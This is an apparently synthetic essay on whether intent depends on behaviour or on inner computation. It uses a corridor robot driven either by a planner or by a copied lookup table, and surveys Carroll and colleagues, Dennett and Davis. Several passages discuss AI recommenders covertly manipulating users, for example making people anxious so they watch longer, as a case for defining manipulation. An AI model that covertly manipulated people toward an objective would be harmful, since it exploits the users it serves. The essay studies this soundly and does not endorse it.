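# Behavioural and mechanistic definitions of intent, and the lookup table that copies an optimal planner

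## A planner, a table of its answers, and the meaning of intent

An artificial intelligence (AI) system intends an outcome if it acts as it does in order to bring that outcome about. Researchers disagree about what determines a system's intent. On a behavioural definition, intent depends only on what the system does and would do, so two systems that respond the same way to every input have the same intent. On a mechanistic definition, intent depends partly on the computation that produces the actions. The disagreement is easiest to see with a lookup table (a stored list that pairs each input with an action) whose actions were copied from a planning program.

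### The corridor

A robot is in a corridor of five cells, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right, and a parcel lies in one of them. The robot can step one cell left or right, pick up the parcel when they are in the same cell, or stop, which ends the run. It gains 10 points for collecting the parcel and loses 1 point for each step. Picking up and stopping carry no penalty.

An optimal planner is a program that compares the consequences of possible actions and picks those that best achieve a given goal, in this case the highest total of points. Course slides from the University of Pennsylvania set out the two quantities that such a program works with. The value of a state is the total that the robot can expect if it acts optimally from there on. The value of an action in that state is the total it can expect if it takes that action first and acts optimally afterwards. (Nothing in the corridor happens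 by chance, so "expect" does no work.)

Suppose the parcel is in cell 5 and the robot in cell 3. A step right costs 1 and leads to cell 4, from which the best possible total is 9, so stepping right is worth 8. A step left costs 1 and leads to cell 2, from which the best possible total is 7, so stepping left is worth 6. Stopping is worth 0. The planner picks "right". This kind of computation is search: the program generates several candidate actions or plans, evaluates them and selects one. With the parcel in cell 5, the planner's sums for the whole corridor come out like this:

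| Robot in cell | Left | Right | Pick up | Stop | Planner's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | wall | 6 | – | 0 | right |
| 2 | 5 | 7 | – | 0 | right |
| 3 | 6 | 8 | – | 0 | right |
| 4 | 7 | 9 | – | 0 | right |
| 5 | 8 | wall | 10 | 0 | pick up |

Now somebody copies the last column into a list, throws away the sums and puts the list into the robot. This list is the restricted table, with 5 entries, one for each position of the robot. It covers one fixed environment, the corridor with the parcel in cell 5. The operator switches the robot off once it has the parcel, so the list needs no entries for later steps.

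The full table has 50 entries, one for each combination of robot position (5), parcel position (5) and whether the robot has already collected the parcel (2). In 10 entries the parcel is to the robot's right and the action is "right". In another 10 it is to the left and the action is "left". In 5 the robot and the parcel share a cell and the action is "pick up". In the other 25 the robot already has the parcel and the action is "stop". Somebody ran the planner on all 50 inputs to fill in the table, but the finished robot makes no comparisons. It finds the row that matches its situation and carries out the action in that row.

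### One policy, several computations

The planner and the full table have the same policy. In *Reinforcement Learning*, a handbook article on how programs learn from reward, Barto describes a policy as the rule an agent uses to select its actions, and defines it as a function that gives the probability of each possible action in each state. In the corridor, every probability is 0 or 1. The definition leaves out how the agent arrives at its choice. In their textbook, also called *Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton and Barto (2018) allow a policy to be anything from a simple lookup table to an extensive search.

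Other parts of computer science make the same distinction in different terms. Drake University's *CS143*, a course in AI, separates the agent function, which maps every possible sequence of sensor readings to an action, from the agent program that implements the function. *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook, writes out the behaviour of a vacuum cleaner in a world of two locations as a table, then treats what makes an agent intelligent or stupid as a question of the right way to fill out the table. This is close to a behavioural definition of intelligence, though the chapter offers it as a way into engineering, not as a theory of mind.

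A three-line rule would also produce the policy shared by the planner and the full table: stop if the parcel is in hand, pick it up if it is in the same cell, otherwise step towards it. The rule neither stores 50 answers nor compares totals. Since more than two processes can usually produce the same policy, anyone who thinks that intent depends on process has to say which differences between processes matter. One candidate, from the study of decision methods, is whether the process solves an optimisation problem to reach a decision. *Policy function approximations (PFAs)* groups together all policies that go directly from the state to a decision without solving one. The page includes both lookup tables and neural networks in this class, although only experiments can settle whether a trained network carries out something like a search internally.

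### Three things called behaviour

Arguments about behavioural definitions go wrong when people switch between meanings of "behaviour" partway through. At least three meanings matter in the corridor.

Behaviour can mean the record of what a system did. If the robot starts in cell 1 and the parcel is in cell 5, the record is four steps right and a pick-up, for a total of 6 points. The planner, the restricted table and the full table all produce this record, and a robot that chose its actions at random could produce it by chance. Someone who defends a behavioural definition doesn't have to say that all four have the same intent, because the record is only a small sample of what each would do.

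Behaviour can also mean the whole policy, including the actions for inputs that never come up. Under this definition, the random robot no longer counts as behaving like the planner. The full table still does, because it gives the same action as the planner on all 50 inputs.

Or it can mean the way a system responds when someone changes its environment. If the robot stays in cell 3 and the parcel is moved to cell 2, the planner and the full table both send the robot left to collect it, for 9 points. The restricted table ignores the parcel's position, so the robot goes right twice, reaches for a parcel that is not there and ends up 2 points down. The full table's policy already covers changes like this because the parcel's position is one of its inputs. It does not cover others, such as a change in the penalty for each step. If that penalty rises from 1 point to 3, with the robot in cell 1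 and the parcel in cell 5, the four steps lose 12 points, which is more than the parcel is worth. A planner that receives the new penalty stops at once. The full table has no column for the penalty, so it sends the robot down the corridor to finish at minus 2. Its maker could add the column, and with two possible penalties the table would have 100 entries. A table is therefore "full" only relative to some list of changes, and a claim that it matches the planner covers only the changes on that list.

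### The intention with which the robot moves

"Intention", the word philosophers mostly use for intent, also covers several things. Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) introduces the subject under three headings: the expression of intention for the future, intentional action, and intention in acting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) illustrates them with the writing of the entry itself. The writer intends to complete the entry by the end of the month, is typing the words intentionally, and is typing with the further intention of writing an introductory sentence. Anscombe thought it implausible that the word has a different sense in each case, and much of the philosophy of intention since then has tried to explain what unites the three.

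The dispute about the lookup table mostly concerns the intention with which a system acts, which is what people want to know when they ask "Why are you doing that?" In an example from *Anscombe and the Unity of Intention* (Melamed, 2020), someone asks this of a traveller on the way to Arezzo, who answers by naming some frescoes. Seeing the frescoes is the intention with which the traveller makes the journey. Likewise, the claim about the robot is that it steps right in order to collect the parcel. Such answers can form a chain. In Anscombe's best-known case, a man moves his arm to pump water, pumps to refill a house's supply, and refills the supply to poison the people who live there. Each step in the chain gives the intention with which he does the one before it.

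Intention for the future fits the corridor badly, and the table is only partly to blame. A person can intend to write a book review before opening the book. The full table carries nothing over from one moment to the next, so it has nowhere to keep an intention of that kind. But a planner that works out one move, makes it and starts afresh in the next cell carries nothing over either. (Michael Bratman's theory, which treats intentions as plans that people commit themselves to, takes this form of intention as its model.)

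The notion of acting intentionally raises a separate puzzle about side effects. Suppose the man at the pump knows that the water is poisoned but only wants to do the job he gets paid for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts him as poisoning the household intentionally, although he does not intend to. Anscombe seems to disagree, because the range of answers by which she defines intentional action excludes his answer that he didn't care about the poison and was only doing his job. Both agree that he is not pumping in order to poison the household. A robot that wears a groove in the floor on its way to the parcel would raise the same difficulty however it computed its moves, which is a good reason to consider only the intention with which it acts.

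Philosophers were arguing about whether process matters to intention before anyone applied the question to AI. Some take an intention to be a mental state that explains the action, and others do not. Donald Davidson at first did not. In 1963 he held that to give the intention with which someone acts is to redescribe the action in terms of a reason, meaning a favourable attitude to actions of some kind plus a belief that this action is of that kind. By 1978 he had accepted that people can intend things they have not begun to do, and that intending is a state in its own right. Most later work followed him. Anscombe continued to reject the mental-state view, but that does not make her a behaviourist about robots. Her test for intentional action is whether a certain kind of "Why?" question applies to it, and on Melamed's reading the final authority on the answer is the agent's own avowal, which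 neither the planner nor the table can give. However, people do ascribe intentions to creatures that cannot answer, and Melamed's examples include a cat lying in wait for a pigeon.

### Behavioural definitions, mechanistic definitions and functionalism

The lookup table entered the discussion of AI through work on manipulation. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) wanted to distinguish systems that influence people by accident from systems whose influence is part of a systematic pattern aimed at some further result. By their definition, a system intends a behaviour if one can understand the system, while it performs the behaviour, as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. They note that this definition can be read as fully behavioural, which makes the system's actual computation irrelevant. On that reading, they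 write, "a lookup table could also be understood as engaging in reasoning" if it contained an optimal planner's outputs. They add that they are making no claim about the system's mind or moral status. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) has since used the definition to distinguish incidental from systematic manipulation.

Two of Carroll and colleagues' cases are lookup tables that recommend content to users. The first covertly influences every user across a diverse set of environments, and they classify it as manipulative. The second covertly influences one person in one setting and acts at random everywhere else. They answer "No (likely)" for this one, because any reward function that described its behaviour would have to pick out that one setting, and so would probably be as complicated as the behaviour itself. Both verdicts depend on how broad the table's influence is. The corridor's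 restricted table falls between the two, since it is narrow but not random.

Under one possible mechanistic definition, the robot in the corridor steps right in order to collect the parcel only if some process inside it generated that step along with others, evaluated them by whether they lead to the parcel, and selected the step on that basis. Other mechanistic definitions require an internal representation of the goal, or a plan that persists over time. Under all of these definitions, two systems with the same policy can differ in intent.

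Behavioural definitions of intent descend from behaviourism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Behaviorism*, philosophical behaviourists hold that to ascribe a belief to someone is to say what that person would tend to do in various situations, not to report an inner state. The entry distinguishes this doctrine from a looser attitude, described by Wilfrid Sellars, that only requires behavioural evidence for claims about the mind. The distinction also matters for AI. A researcher can define intent mechanistically and still rely on behavioural tests because she has no better way to find out what happens inside a model. Carroll and colleagues are willing to look inside, and suggest for one of their examples that a model's internals might show it reasoning about how to influence people.

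Functionalism arose partly from problems with behaviourism. Someone who believes it is going to rain may still leave his umbrella at home because he enjoys getting wet, so the belief has no characteristic behaviour until one adds what else he wants. Functionalists therefore define a mental state by its causal relations to stimulation, behaviour and other mental states, and leave open what the state is made of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) describes an early version that borrowed the "machine table" from computing. For each combination of internal state and input, such a table gives the next state and the output. This differs from a lookup table. The corridor's full lookup table corresponds to a machine table with only one state, so a belief and a desire cannot combine in it.

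This puts functionalism between the other two positions. As in the behavioural position, material doesn't matter, so a planner on a chip and a clerk who does the same sums on paper could have the same states. But as in the mechanistic position, what happens between input and action does matter, and there the two robots differ. In cell 3 the planner passes through states in which stepping right has the value 8 and stepping left has the value 6, and no state of the full table plays either role. Functionalist theories vary in how much of that detail they include in the role of an intention, and those that include less may find less of a difference between the robots.

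With the parcel in cell 5 and the robot in cell 3, the robot steps right whether the planner or the full table controls it. The planner's robot is presumably trying to get the parcel. Is the table's robot trying to get it too, and does it reason? Carroll and colleagues link these questions, since on their account a system has intent when one can understand it as reasoning. But someone might grant that the table's robot is trying to get the parcel and deny that it reasons. Ned Block raises the question about reasoning for intelligence in general, using an imagined machine that holds a conversation by retrieving stored replies.

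## The argument that intent needs no particular inner process

Carroll and colleagues arrived at the lookup table while trying to define when a system's influence on people counts as manipulation. A system that recommends videos can change what people want and believe, even if nobody at the company that built it intended this. If manipulation required a designer who intended it, the cases that worry them most would not count, so their definition refers to the system's intent.

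### Accidents, incentives and intent

"Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems" draws on earlier writing about manipulation for four concepts that a definition might use: incentives, intent, harm and covertness. Its proposed definition leaves out harm. It counts a system as manipulative when the system behaves as though it were intentionally and covertly pursuing an incentive to change a person or another agent.

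Requiring intent excludes accidental effects. Suppose a website lists its videos in alphabetical order, and a viewer goes from a clip about earthenware to one about earthquakes, becomes anxious and stays up watching more. The website has changed him, and he may not have noticed. But supposing that the website is trying to make him anxious wouldn't help anyone predict the next clip, because alphabetical order already predicts it perfectly.

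An incentive is different from intent. Suppose a company trains a recommender and rewards it for minutes watched, and anxious people watch for longer. Then the training rewards the recommender for making people anxious. This incentive comes from the scoring rule and the viewers, and it existed before training began. Training may have stopped before the recommender learned to make people anxious, in which case the incentive produced no intent.

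A system can also meet the definition without having a training incentive of its own. Somebody filled in the full table in the corridor by copying the planner's answers, without any training. A recommender could be made the same way, by copying answers from a system that had learned to make people anxious. It would behave as though it were pursuing a training incentive, and the definition requires only that behaviour.

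Carroll and colleagues define a system as having intent if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. In the recommender example, the behaviour is making people anxious and the objective is minutes watched. The anxiety is a means to that objective, like the refilled water supply in Anscombe's example. The objective need not be one that a designer chose or that training rewarded. Because the definition depends on how someone could understand the system, they can offer a "fully behavioral lens" as one way of applying it.

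### The argument in four steps

Carroll and colleagues adopt this definition because it suits their purpose, and they don't derive it from anything more basic. Someone who wants to defend the behavioural reading in general needs an argument, since plenty of people think that a list of 50 answers intends nothing. One can build the argument like this:

1. People ascribe intent to a system in order to explain and predict what it does.
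2. The full table supports the same predictions as the planner.
3. A difference between two systems that changes no prediction about what they will do should not change the verdict on whether they have intent.
4. So if the planner's robot steps right in order to collect the parcel, the table's robot does too.

The conclusion is conditional because the premises don't establish that the planner intends anything. The argument only rules out attributing intent to one robot and not the other. Someone who thinks that a program for a five-cell corridor is too simple to have intentions can accept the whole argument and deny intent to both.

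Premise 1, that intent is for explaining and predicting action, has a school of philosophy behind it called interpretationism. According to *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024), interpretationists hold roughly that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them, and is rational, explains its behaviour well. People pass this test and apples fail it. The paper applies the test to language models that use a name to refer to something new, and argues that such output is easier to explain by beliefs, desires and intentions than by the details of how the model works. (Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, the practice of predicting a system by ascribing goals and beliefs to it, comes from the same school.)

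The problem with premise 1 is that any behaviour fits some objective, as Carroll and colleagues acknowledge. A falling apple, for example, perfectly fits the objective of falling. Critics who raise this problem accept that a goal can predict what a system does but deny that this is enough for intent. A defender must then add that the goal has to predict the behaviour better, or more briefly, than some rival description does. Carroll and colleagues relied on something like this when they doubted that the table that influenced one person in one setting was manipulative. People also ascribe intent in order to blame, and prediction may not be all that matters for that purpose.

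Premise 2 is true by construction for the 50 inputs on which somebody copied the planner's answers. It is false of the restricted table, and of the full table once the penalty for a step can change. So if the planner adapts to a change in the environment and the table doesn't, that is an objection to premise 2. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) treats this kind of adaptation as the mark of a behavioural form of intention, and a robot that walks right wherever the parcel lies would not show it. Another objection to premise 2 is that, outside a toy corridor, a table that matched a planner on every input would be too big to build. A defender can concede both objections and keep the principle, but must then accept that few tables will have intent, and perhaps none that anyone will ever build.

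People who accept that the table imitates the planner perfectly but deny that it has intent must reject premise 3. Ned Block objects in this way when he grants that his machine converses as well as an intelligent speaker but denies that it is intelligent. All definitions that require some process or representation inside the system also conflict with premise 3. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein examine both internal representations and dispositions to act when they ask whether language models have beliefs, desires and intentions. If premise 3 were true, the representations would matter only as evidence of what the models are disposed to do.

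A case in *AI Wellbeing* (2025) illustrates the alternative. Park and colleagues built language agents in 2023 that keep a running text record called a memory stream. One agent's initial description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party, and the agents consider their goals in a special step when they decide whether to attend to something new. The best candidate for a belief in such an agent is a sentence in the memory stream that states it. Someone who identifies the belief with that sentence can point to where it is stored. On that view, a table that produced the same behaviour without any such sentence would lack the belief, and premise 3 would be false.

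There is also a gap between premises 1 and 3. According to premise 1, people ascribe intent to explain and predict, but premise 3 covers only prediction. The two robots are equally predictable, but they step right for different reasons. The planner's robot does so because the program gave a step right the value 8 and a step left the value 6, while the table's robot does so because the matching row contains the word "right". The row contains that word because somebody ran the planner, and objections from the table's origin start from this fact.

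A defender can reply that another explanation fits both robots. Each steps right because the parcel is on the right, and would have stepped left if the parcel had been on the left. This is a real explanation, because it tells a bystander what to move to send the robot the other way, and knowing the 8 and the 6 would not help him do that. But he might also want to know what makes the robot respond to the parcel's position at all, and the answer differs between the planner and the table. If "in order to collect the parcel" is also supposed to answer that question, he has no reason to accept premise 3.

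### Intent without reasoning

Even if the argument succeeds, and the table's robot does step right in order to collect the parcel, it doesn't follow that the table reasons. People call an action reasoned partly to explain and predict it, but also to report what happened between the question and the answer. Suppose two pupils are asked for the product of 17 and 24, and both write 408, one by multiplying and the other from memory. Even if the second pupil had memorised every product that could ever come up, so that no test could separate the two, a teacher who knew this would not say that both had worked it out. The difference between the pupils changes no prediction, but it does change whether each counts as having reasoned. Premise 3 is therefore false when "reasons" replaces "has intent", at least for the ordinary notion of reasoning, whether or not it is true of intent.

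Carroll and colleagues require only that one can understand a system as reasoning, which is weaker than requiring that it reason. An astronomer who calculates the Earth's orbit can treat the Earth as a single point and get the right answer, although the Earth is not a point. Likewise, someone can treat the full table as comparing a step right with a step left and get all 50 actions right, although the finished robot compares nothing. The table therefore meets their condition for intent without doing any reasoning. Their sentence about lookup tables also claims only that one could understand a table as engaging in reasoning.

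*AI Wellbeing* attributes to Donald Davidson and Dennett the view that to have beliefs and desires is simply to behave in a way that others can suitably interpret as rational in light of them. On this view, if others can suitably interpret the table's robot as wanting the parcel, it wants the parcel. It does not necessarily reason as well, because beliefs and desires are standing states, which a person has even while asleep, whereas reasoning happens at a particular time and has steps. Someone who holds this view can consistently say that the robot wants the parcel and has never worked out how to get it.

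People often act with an intention but without reasoning. A driver brakes at a red light in order to stop, without comparing braking with the alternatives. This shows that an action can have an intention behind it when no reasoning takes place at that moment. But the driver reasons about other things, probably reasoned about braking when she learned to drive, and could do so now if the road were icy. None of this is true of the table, so the example doesn't establish that something that never reasons can intend.

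Reasoning also occurs without the matching intent. A novelist can work out in detail how to poison a household without intending to harm anyone. The planner compared routes to a parcel when somebody ran it to fill in the table, but there was no robot to send.

The weaker conclusion is enough for Carroll and colleagues' purpose. A lookup table that systematically makes people anxious so that they watch more has the same effect on them as a planner with the same policy, and a regulator can count such cases without settling whether the table thinks.

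### Sorting a bookshelf

Zack Davis (2020) proposed something similar three years earlier in *Algorithmic Intent*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong. He uses "algorithmic" to specify that he means the goal implied by a system's inputs and outputs, not how it feels to be the system. He thinks words often gain broader senses in this way. A child who has only used "water" for the liquid can learn that ice is a form of water, and people can keep using both senses as long as they take care not to confuse them.

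Davis's main comparison is with sorting. He says it would be silly for someone who had never seen a computer to insist that it does only "artificial sorting" because it intends nothing, while a woman tidying her bookshelf intends to put her books in order. The woman and the computer differ in almost every way. She has to recognise titles from the light that reaches her eyes, and she looks forward to finding her books more easily. She probably won't make her comparisons in the same sequence as any particular program, but the standard programs quicksort and merge sort also differ from each other in this. In each case a list goes in and the same items come out in order, and general theorems about sorting hold for all of them, so it is useful to have one word for what they do.

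The sorting analogy supports less than it seems to. Davis grants that a computer sorts without intent, so the example shows only that a word for an activity can reasonably cover very different processes. His notion of sorting also depends partly on process. He writes that the items have to be compared for the answer to come out right, and one of his general results is that a process that can only compare two items at a time needs on the order of *n* log *n* comparisons for a list of *n* items. A lookup table that stored the sorted version of every possible list would make no comparisons, and whether it sorts is the same puzzle as in the corridor example.

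His separate test for intent is whether attributing goals to a system makes its effects easier to predict than simulating its detailed actions and internal state would. If it does, the system is an optimisation process and intent causes its behaviour. Another sign, which he takes from Alex Flint, is that the system recovers from disturbance. If someone scrambles the books while the woman is out of the room, she comes back and sorts them again. If someone scrambles a part of the list that a sorting program has already sorted, the program generally carries on and leaves the mistake in place. By this test the full table is more like the woman than like the program, because its robot turns round when someone moves the parcel behind it.

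Davis wants the word mostly for people, and in particular for motives that they hide from themselves, a theme he takes from the economist Robin Hanson. He gives the example of a father who sets out to discuss feelings peacefully with his teenage son and is afraid of losing control and making threats. Someone who forgets to carry the one and gets 161 for 143 plus 28 has made a mistake that serves no purpose, and will say "oops" when a friend points it out. The father's outbursts, by contrast, come when peaceful talk isn't getting him what he wants, so anyone who knows what he wants can predict them. Yet he may sincerely deny that he threatens his son to get his way. On Melamed's reading of Anscombe, the agent's own avowal has the final authority, but cases like the father's are a good reason to doubt that it should.

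However, Davis describes intent as the cause of optimised behaviour, whatever that cause turns out to be. He is therefore not a pure behaviourist about intent, since he treats behaviour as evidence for it and not the whole of it. Someone who follows him could agree that intent lies behind the table's moves but hesitate to place it in the table, since the planner supplied every move.

### Whether the word stretches too far

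Viliam, a commenter on Davis's essay, objected that Davis had widened "intent" to cover any kind of optimisation. On this usage, one could say that a man has white skin because he intends to get more vitamin D from the sun, even though he has no idea what vitamin D is. Viliam also asked over what period a system has to recover from disturbance, and whether it would show an intent to keep getting the vitamin if the atmosphere changed and the man's distant descendants evolved a different skin colour. Viliam worried that an inattentive reader would take the word in its usual, narrower sense and assume everything that sense implies.

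Some of Davis's own examples are open to the complaint. He takes one from Hanson and Kevin Simler, about primates that comb dirt and parasites out of each other's fur. They spend longer on it than they need to and mostly groom others, not themselves. The time a species spends grooming is related to the size of its groups but not to how much hair it has. Davis concludes that grooming is at least partly a signal of trust. That may well be right, but natural selection could have shaped grooming to signal trust without any animal grooming in order to signal it, and a comparison between species cannot distinguish these two possibilities.

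Said Achmiz, another commenter, answered Viliam with Dennett's intentional stance. He argued that "algorithmic intent" is appropriate only where treating behaviour as directed at a goal makes its description substantially shorter, and he thought the vitamin D case clearly fails this condition. That seems correct for one man over one lifetime, because the supposed goal adds nothing to an account of genes and pigment. It is less clear for a population over thousands of years, since a goal might briefly sum up a long history of selection. Achmiz didn't address the question about time.

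A third commenter, gjm, doubted that short descriptions should decide the matter. Davis had ended his essay by claiming that he may care only about which descriptions shorten the message needed to report his observations. gjm replied that if nothing else counted, people should strip all redundancy from their language, which would make it harder to learn and every error more harmful. gjm added that Davis had not shown that his broad sense of "intent" shortens messages. Most conversations about intent are about humans, gjm argued, and a definition that makes those less clear could do more harm than good overall.

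The objection I find hardest to set aside came from Richard Kennaway, and it concerns fear.

The essay opens with someone who kept quiet because he expected bad consequences but denies that he was afraid. The other speaker asks him what he thinks fear is. Kennaway answered that fear is an emotional response to expected bad consequences, and that people can expect them with or without it. Two people could keep the same secret for the same reason, one frightened and the other calm. "Fear" therefore doesn't work like "sorting", and Davis needs a reason to think that "intent" does.

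One way to limit the stretching is to mark the new sense with a prefix. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that the models people talk to can be understood as quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, and he treats whether they have genuine minds as a separate question. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, explains that Chalmers defines a quasi-belief as interpretationists define a belief, but stipulates this as the meaning of a new term rather than offering it as a theory of belief. Congdon finds the terms useful and gives the example of Claude, Anthropic's language model, which seemed to quasi-desire to send appreciative emails to famous computer scientists.

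Davis had rejected prefixes like "quasi-" in 2020. Fireflies of the genus *Photuris* lure their prey with the mating signal of another species, and he would call this deceptive, not quasi-deceptive, although fireflies cannot put the plan into words. He thinks the broad senses of mental words are often more useful than the narrow ones, which people invented for dealing with each other.

If the four-step argument concludes only that the table's robot has a quasi-intent to collect the parcel, premise 1 is true by stipulation and even Block could accept the conclusion. Without the prefix "quasi-", premise 1 can support a claim about what intention is only if interpretationism or something close to it is true. The stipulated sense is enough for Carroll and colleagues, because they need a term for systematic influence and make no claim about the system's mind.

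## When describing a system by its goals is justified

Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that any behaviour fits some objective. A behavioural definition of intent therefore needs a rule for when describing a system by its goals is justified. Without one, a stone in a field would count as wanting to lie there. The best-known rule comes from Daniel Dennett.

### Three ways to predict a robot

In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) distinguishes three strategies for predicting what something will do. Someone who takes the physical stance finds out what the thing is made of and applies the laws of physics. A cook does a simple version of this when she predicts what will happen if she leaves a pot on the burner. Someone who takes the design stance ignores the materials and assumes that the thing will do what it was designed to do. Most people can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing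 whether it runs on a spring or a battery, though they would need physics to predict what it would do if it were filled with liquid helium. Someone who takes the intentional stance treats the thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants.

Suppose the robot is in cell 3 and the parcel is in cell 5. To predict the robot's next move from the physical stance, one would trace currents through its circuits. From the design stance, one would need the list if the full table controls the robot, or the sums if the planner does. From the intentional stance, one reasons that the robot can detect the parcel and wants it, so it will step right. This reasoning requires neither the list nor the sums, and it gives the right answer for all 50 inputs with either controller.

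Dennett claims that anything is a believer in the fullest sense if this strategy reliably predicts much of its behaviour. He separates this from a second claim, that the pattern in a creature's behaviour comes from a matching pattern in its brain. He expects some version of the second claim to prove true of people, but he treats it as a hypothesis, and the first claim would stand even if the second were false. The second claim is false of the full table, because nothing in the finished robot corresponds to wanting the parcel, but the robot still counts as a believer by Dennett's definition.

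Dennett considers the objection that even a stone can be described by goals, using the lectern in his lecture room as his example. If the lectern were rational, believed it stood at the centre of the civilised world and wanted above all to stay there, it would not move, and it doesn't. Dennett rejects this description because everyone already knew the lectern would do nothing, and the beliefs and desires were chosen to fit. Describing the full lookup table by its goal passes this test, because someone who has never seen the table's entries and learns only that the robot is after the parcel can make 50 correct predictions.

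Dennett grants a thermostat about half a dozen beliefs, but he thinks they have very little content, because the same mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. Its beliefs are about a particular boiler only because somebody connected it to that boiler. A device with eyes, some knowledge of geography and a choice of fuel suppliers would be much harder to move to another job, and he sees no sharp line between the thermostat and a person. The full table is near the thermostat's end of the scale. With different wiring, its 50 rows could run a lift in a five-storey building, with floors replacing cells, a waiting passenger replacing the parcel, and "up" and "down" replacing "right" and "left". But the planner's program could run the lift too, so being easy to reuse is no reason to treat the two robots differently.

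Jonathan Bennett's *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes a stricter test, the "unity condition", by which talk of beliefs and wants is legitimate only when it unifies episodes that otherwise have little in common. A fox that digs at a burrow, lies in wait by a hen house and tips over a bin does three things that have little in common except that each is a way to get food. A thermostat's switchings already have something in common, because each happens when the temperature crosses a setting. The table seems closer to the thermostat, because comparing two cell numbers is enough to sort its rows into left, right and pick up. A lookup table for a robot that also opened doors, charged its battery and asked for directions would come closer to meeting Bennett's condition.

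In Dennett's view, people are free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but how well it works is an objective fact. One worry is that a rule based on prediction makes goals depend on who is predicting, since an engineer who has memorised the list gains nothing from the stance. Robert Nozick put this worry to Dennett using the example of Martians who can predict people from their particles alone, as engineers predict thermostats. Dennett replies that the Martians could predict the exact movements of a stockbroker's fingers as he orders 500 shares, but they would miss a real pattern in the world unless they saw that countless other movements would have placed the same order. Similarly, an engineer who knows the list but has never noticed the parcel couldn't say what the list has in common with one for a robot that has legs and different commands.

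### Fifty entries and one sentence

According to *Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991), a pattern in data is real if some description of the data is shorter than a full list, whether or not anyone ever thinks of that description. Dennett's example is a set of pictures of 900 dots each, all showing five black bars on white but with different amounts of random noise. Listing every dot in a picture takes 900 bits. If there is little noise, sending "ten black, ten white, and so on" with a list of exceptions takes far fewer. By the same criterion, a system's goals are real when referring to them makes the description of its behaviour shorter.

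Daniel Dennett gives the example of a chess computer inside the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by one simple rule about their neighbours. Mathematicians have shown that a general-purpose computer can in principle exist in such a grid, so a chess program can too. Someone could predict the program's next move by calculating a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand steps, or by working out the best move available to it.

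The corridor allows an exact count. Two bits are enough to pick one of four actions, so the full table's 50 entries take 100 bits. The competing description is "It wants the parcel in the fewest steps." This has 40 characters, counting spaces and the full stop, and at the usual 8 bits per character it takes 320 bits. So in a corridor of five cells the list is actually shorter. However, a corridor of *n* cells needs 2*n*² entries, and the sentence stays the same. The sentence becomes shorter at nine cells, where the list takes 324 bits. At 100 cells, the list has 20,000 entries and takes 40,000 bits. (These figures leave out the cost of knowing English and working out what the sentence implies, which the receiver pays once for all the robots she will ever hear about.)

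Describing the robot by its goal can be shorter than listing its actions even if the robot makes mistakes. Suppose the 100-cell table departs from the sentence in some rows, and the sender adds a list of these exceptions. Each exception takes 15 bits to identify the row and 2 to give the action. The sentence plus exceptions remains shorter than the full list until the robot goes wrong in about 2,300 rows, or 12 per cent. A sender who doesn't need every detail can say "It wants the parcel, but makes mistakes", which is shorter still.

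Compression shows that the table has a pattern, but not that the pattern involves a goal. The rule "step towards the parcel, pick it up, stop" doesn't mention wants, and it is about as short as "the robot wants the parcel". The two descriptions predict different behaviour if somebody locks a door across the corridor and leaves a way round through another room. A robot that wants the parcel should take the detour, while one that steps towards it should stop at the door. The planner would take the detour if it received the new map. The full table has no column for doors, so the rule describes it at least as well as the goal does. If the table had columns for doors, rooms and stairs, the rule would grow longer with each addition, while the description of the goal would stay the same length. The case for ascribing a goal to a table is therefore stronger when the table covers a wider variety of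 obstacles.

### Whether every behaviour fits some goal

Someone could fill in the table's 50 rows by rolling a four-sided die, and the robot would then move aimlessly around the corridor. But a utility function, which assigns a score to each possible course of events, can give 1 point for doing exactly what the rows list and 0 for anything else. The robot maximises this function perfectly, and a similar function exists for any policy. So if having a goal just means maximising some utility function, every system has a goal.

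The usual reply is that only simple goals count. Stating the twitching robot's utility function requires stating all 50 rows, which takes the same 100 bits as the table, so describing the robot by its goal saves nothing. The simplicity requirement excludes nearly every possible table. If any of four actions can go in any row, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible tables but fewer than 2⁹⁰ descriptions shorter than 90 bits. So fewer than one table in a thousand has a description that saves more than 10 bits, whether or not the description mentions a goal.

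The length of a description depends on the language. If "glorping" meant acting on these particular 50 rows, "It wants to glorp" would be very short. Dennett addresses a similar trick, in which each picture gets a proper name and only the name is transmitted. A system that could name every possible picture of 900 dots would need names of up to 900 bits, so on the whole the names save nothing. Likewise, people can invent a short word for any one table, but not for all of them, so the comparison is fair if they choose the language before seeing the table.

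Complicated goals cause more trouble. *Grokking the Intentional Stance* (jbkjr, 2021) applied Dennett's rule to AI, and in a comment on it Chris_Leong asked which goals people recognise as goals. Leong's example is printing every number that meets 20 conditions and avoids 300 exceptions, which hardly sounds like a goal until one learns that it is done to comply with the law. A tax clerk may be pursuing a goal of this kind. "She applies the tax code" describes it briefly, but only for people who already have the code. Leong doubts that people have an objective process for tightening or loosening these conditions.

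A simplicity test also admits the falling apple, because "It wants to be lower" is as simple as a goal can be. We can exclude the apple only by comparing that goal with the best rival explanation, a law of motion that is also short and predicts more, including the apple's speed. Laurent Orseau and colleagues built such a comparison in 2018, as MacDermott, Fox and colleagues explain in their work on measurement. Orseau's method starts from a range of possible utility functions, gives the simpler ones more weight, and uses the observed behaviour to estimate the probability that a system is an "agent" and not "just a device".

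### A measure of goal-directedness

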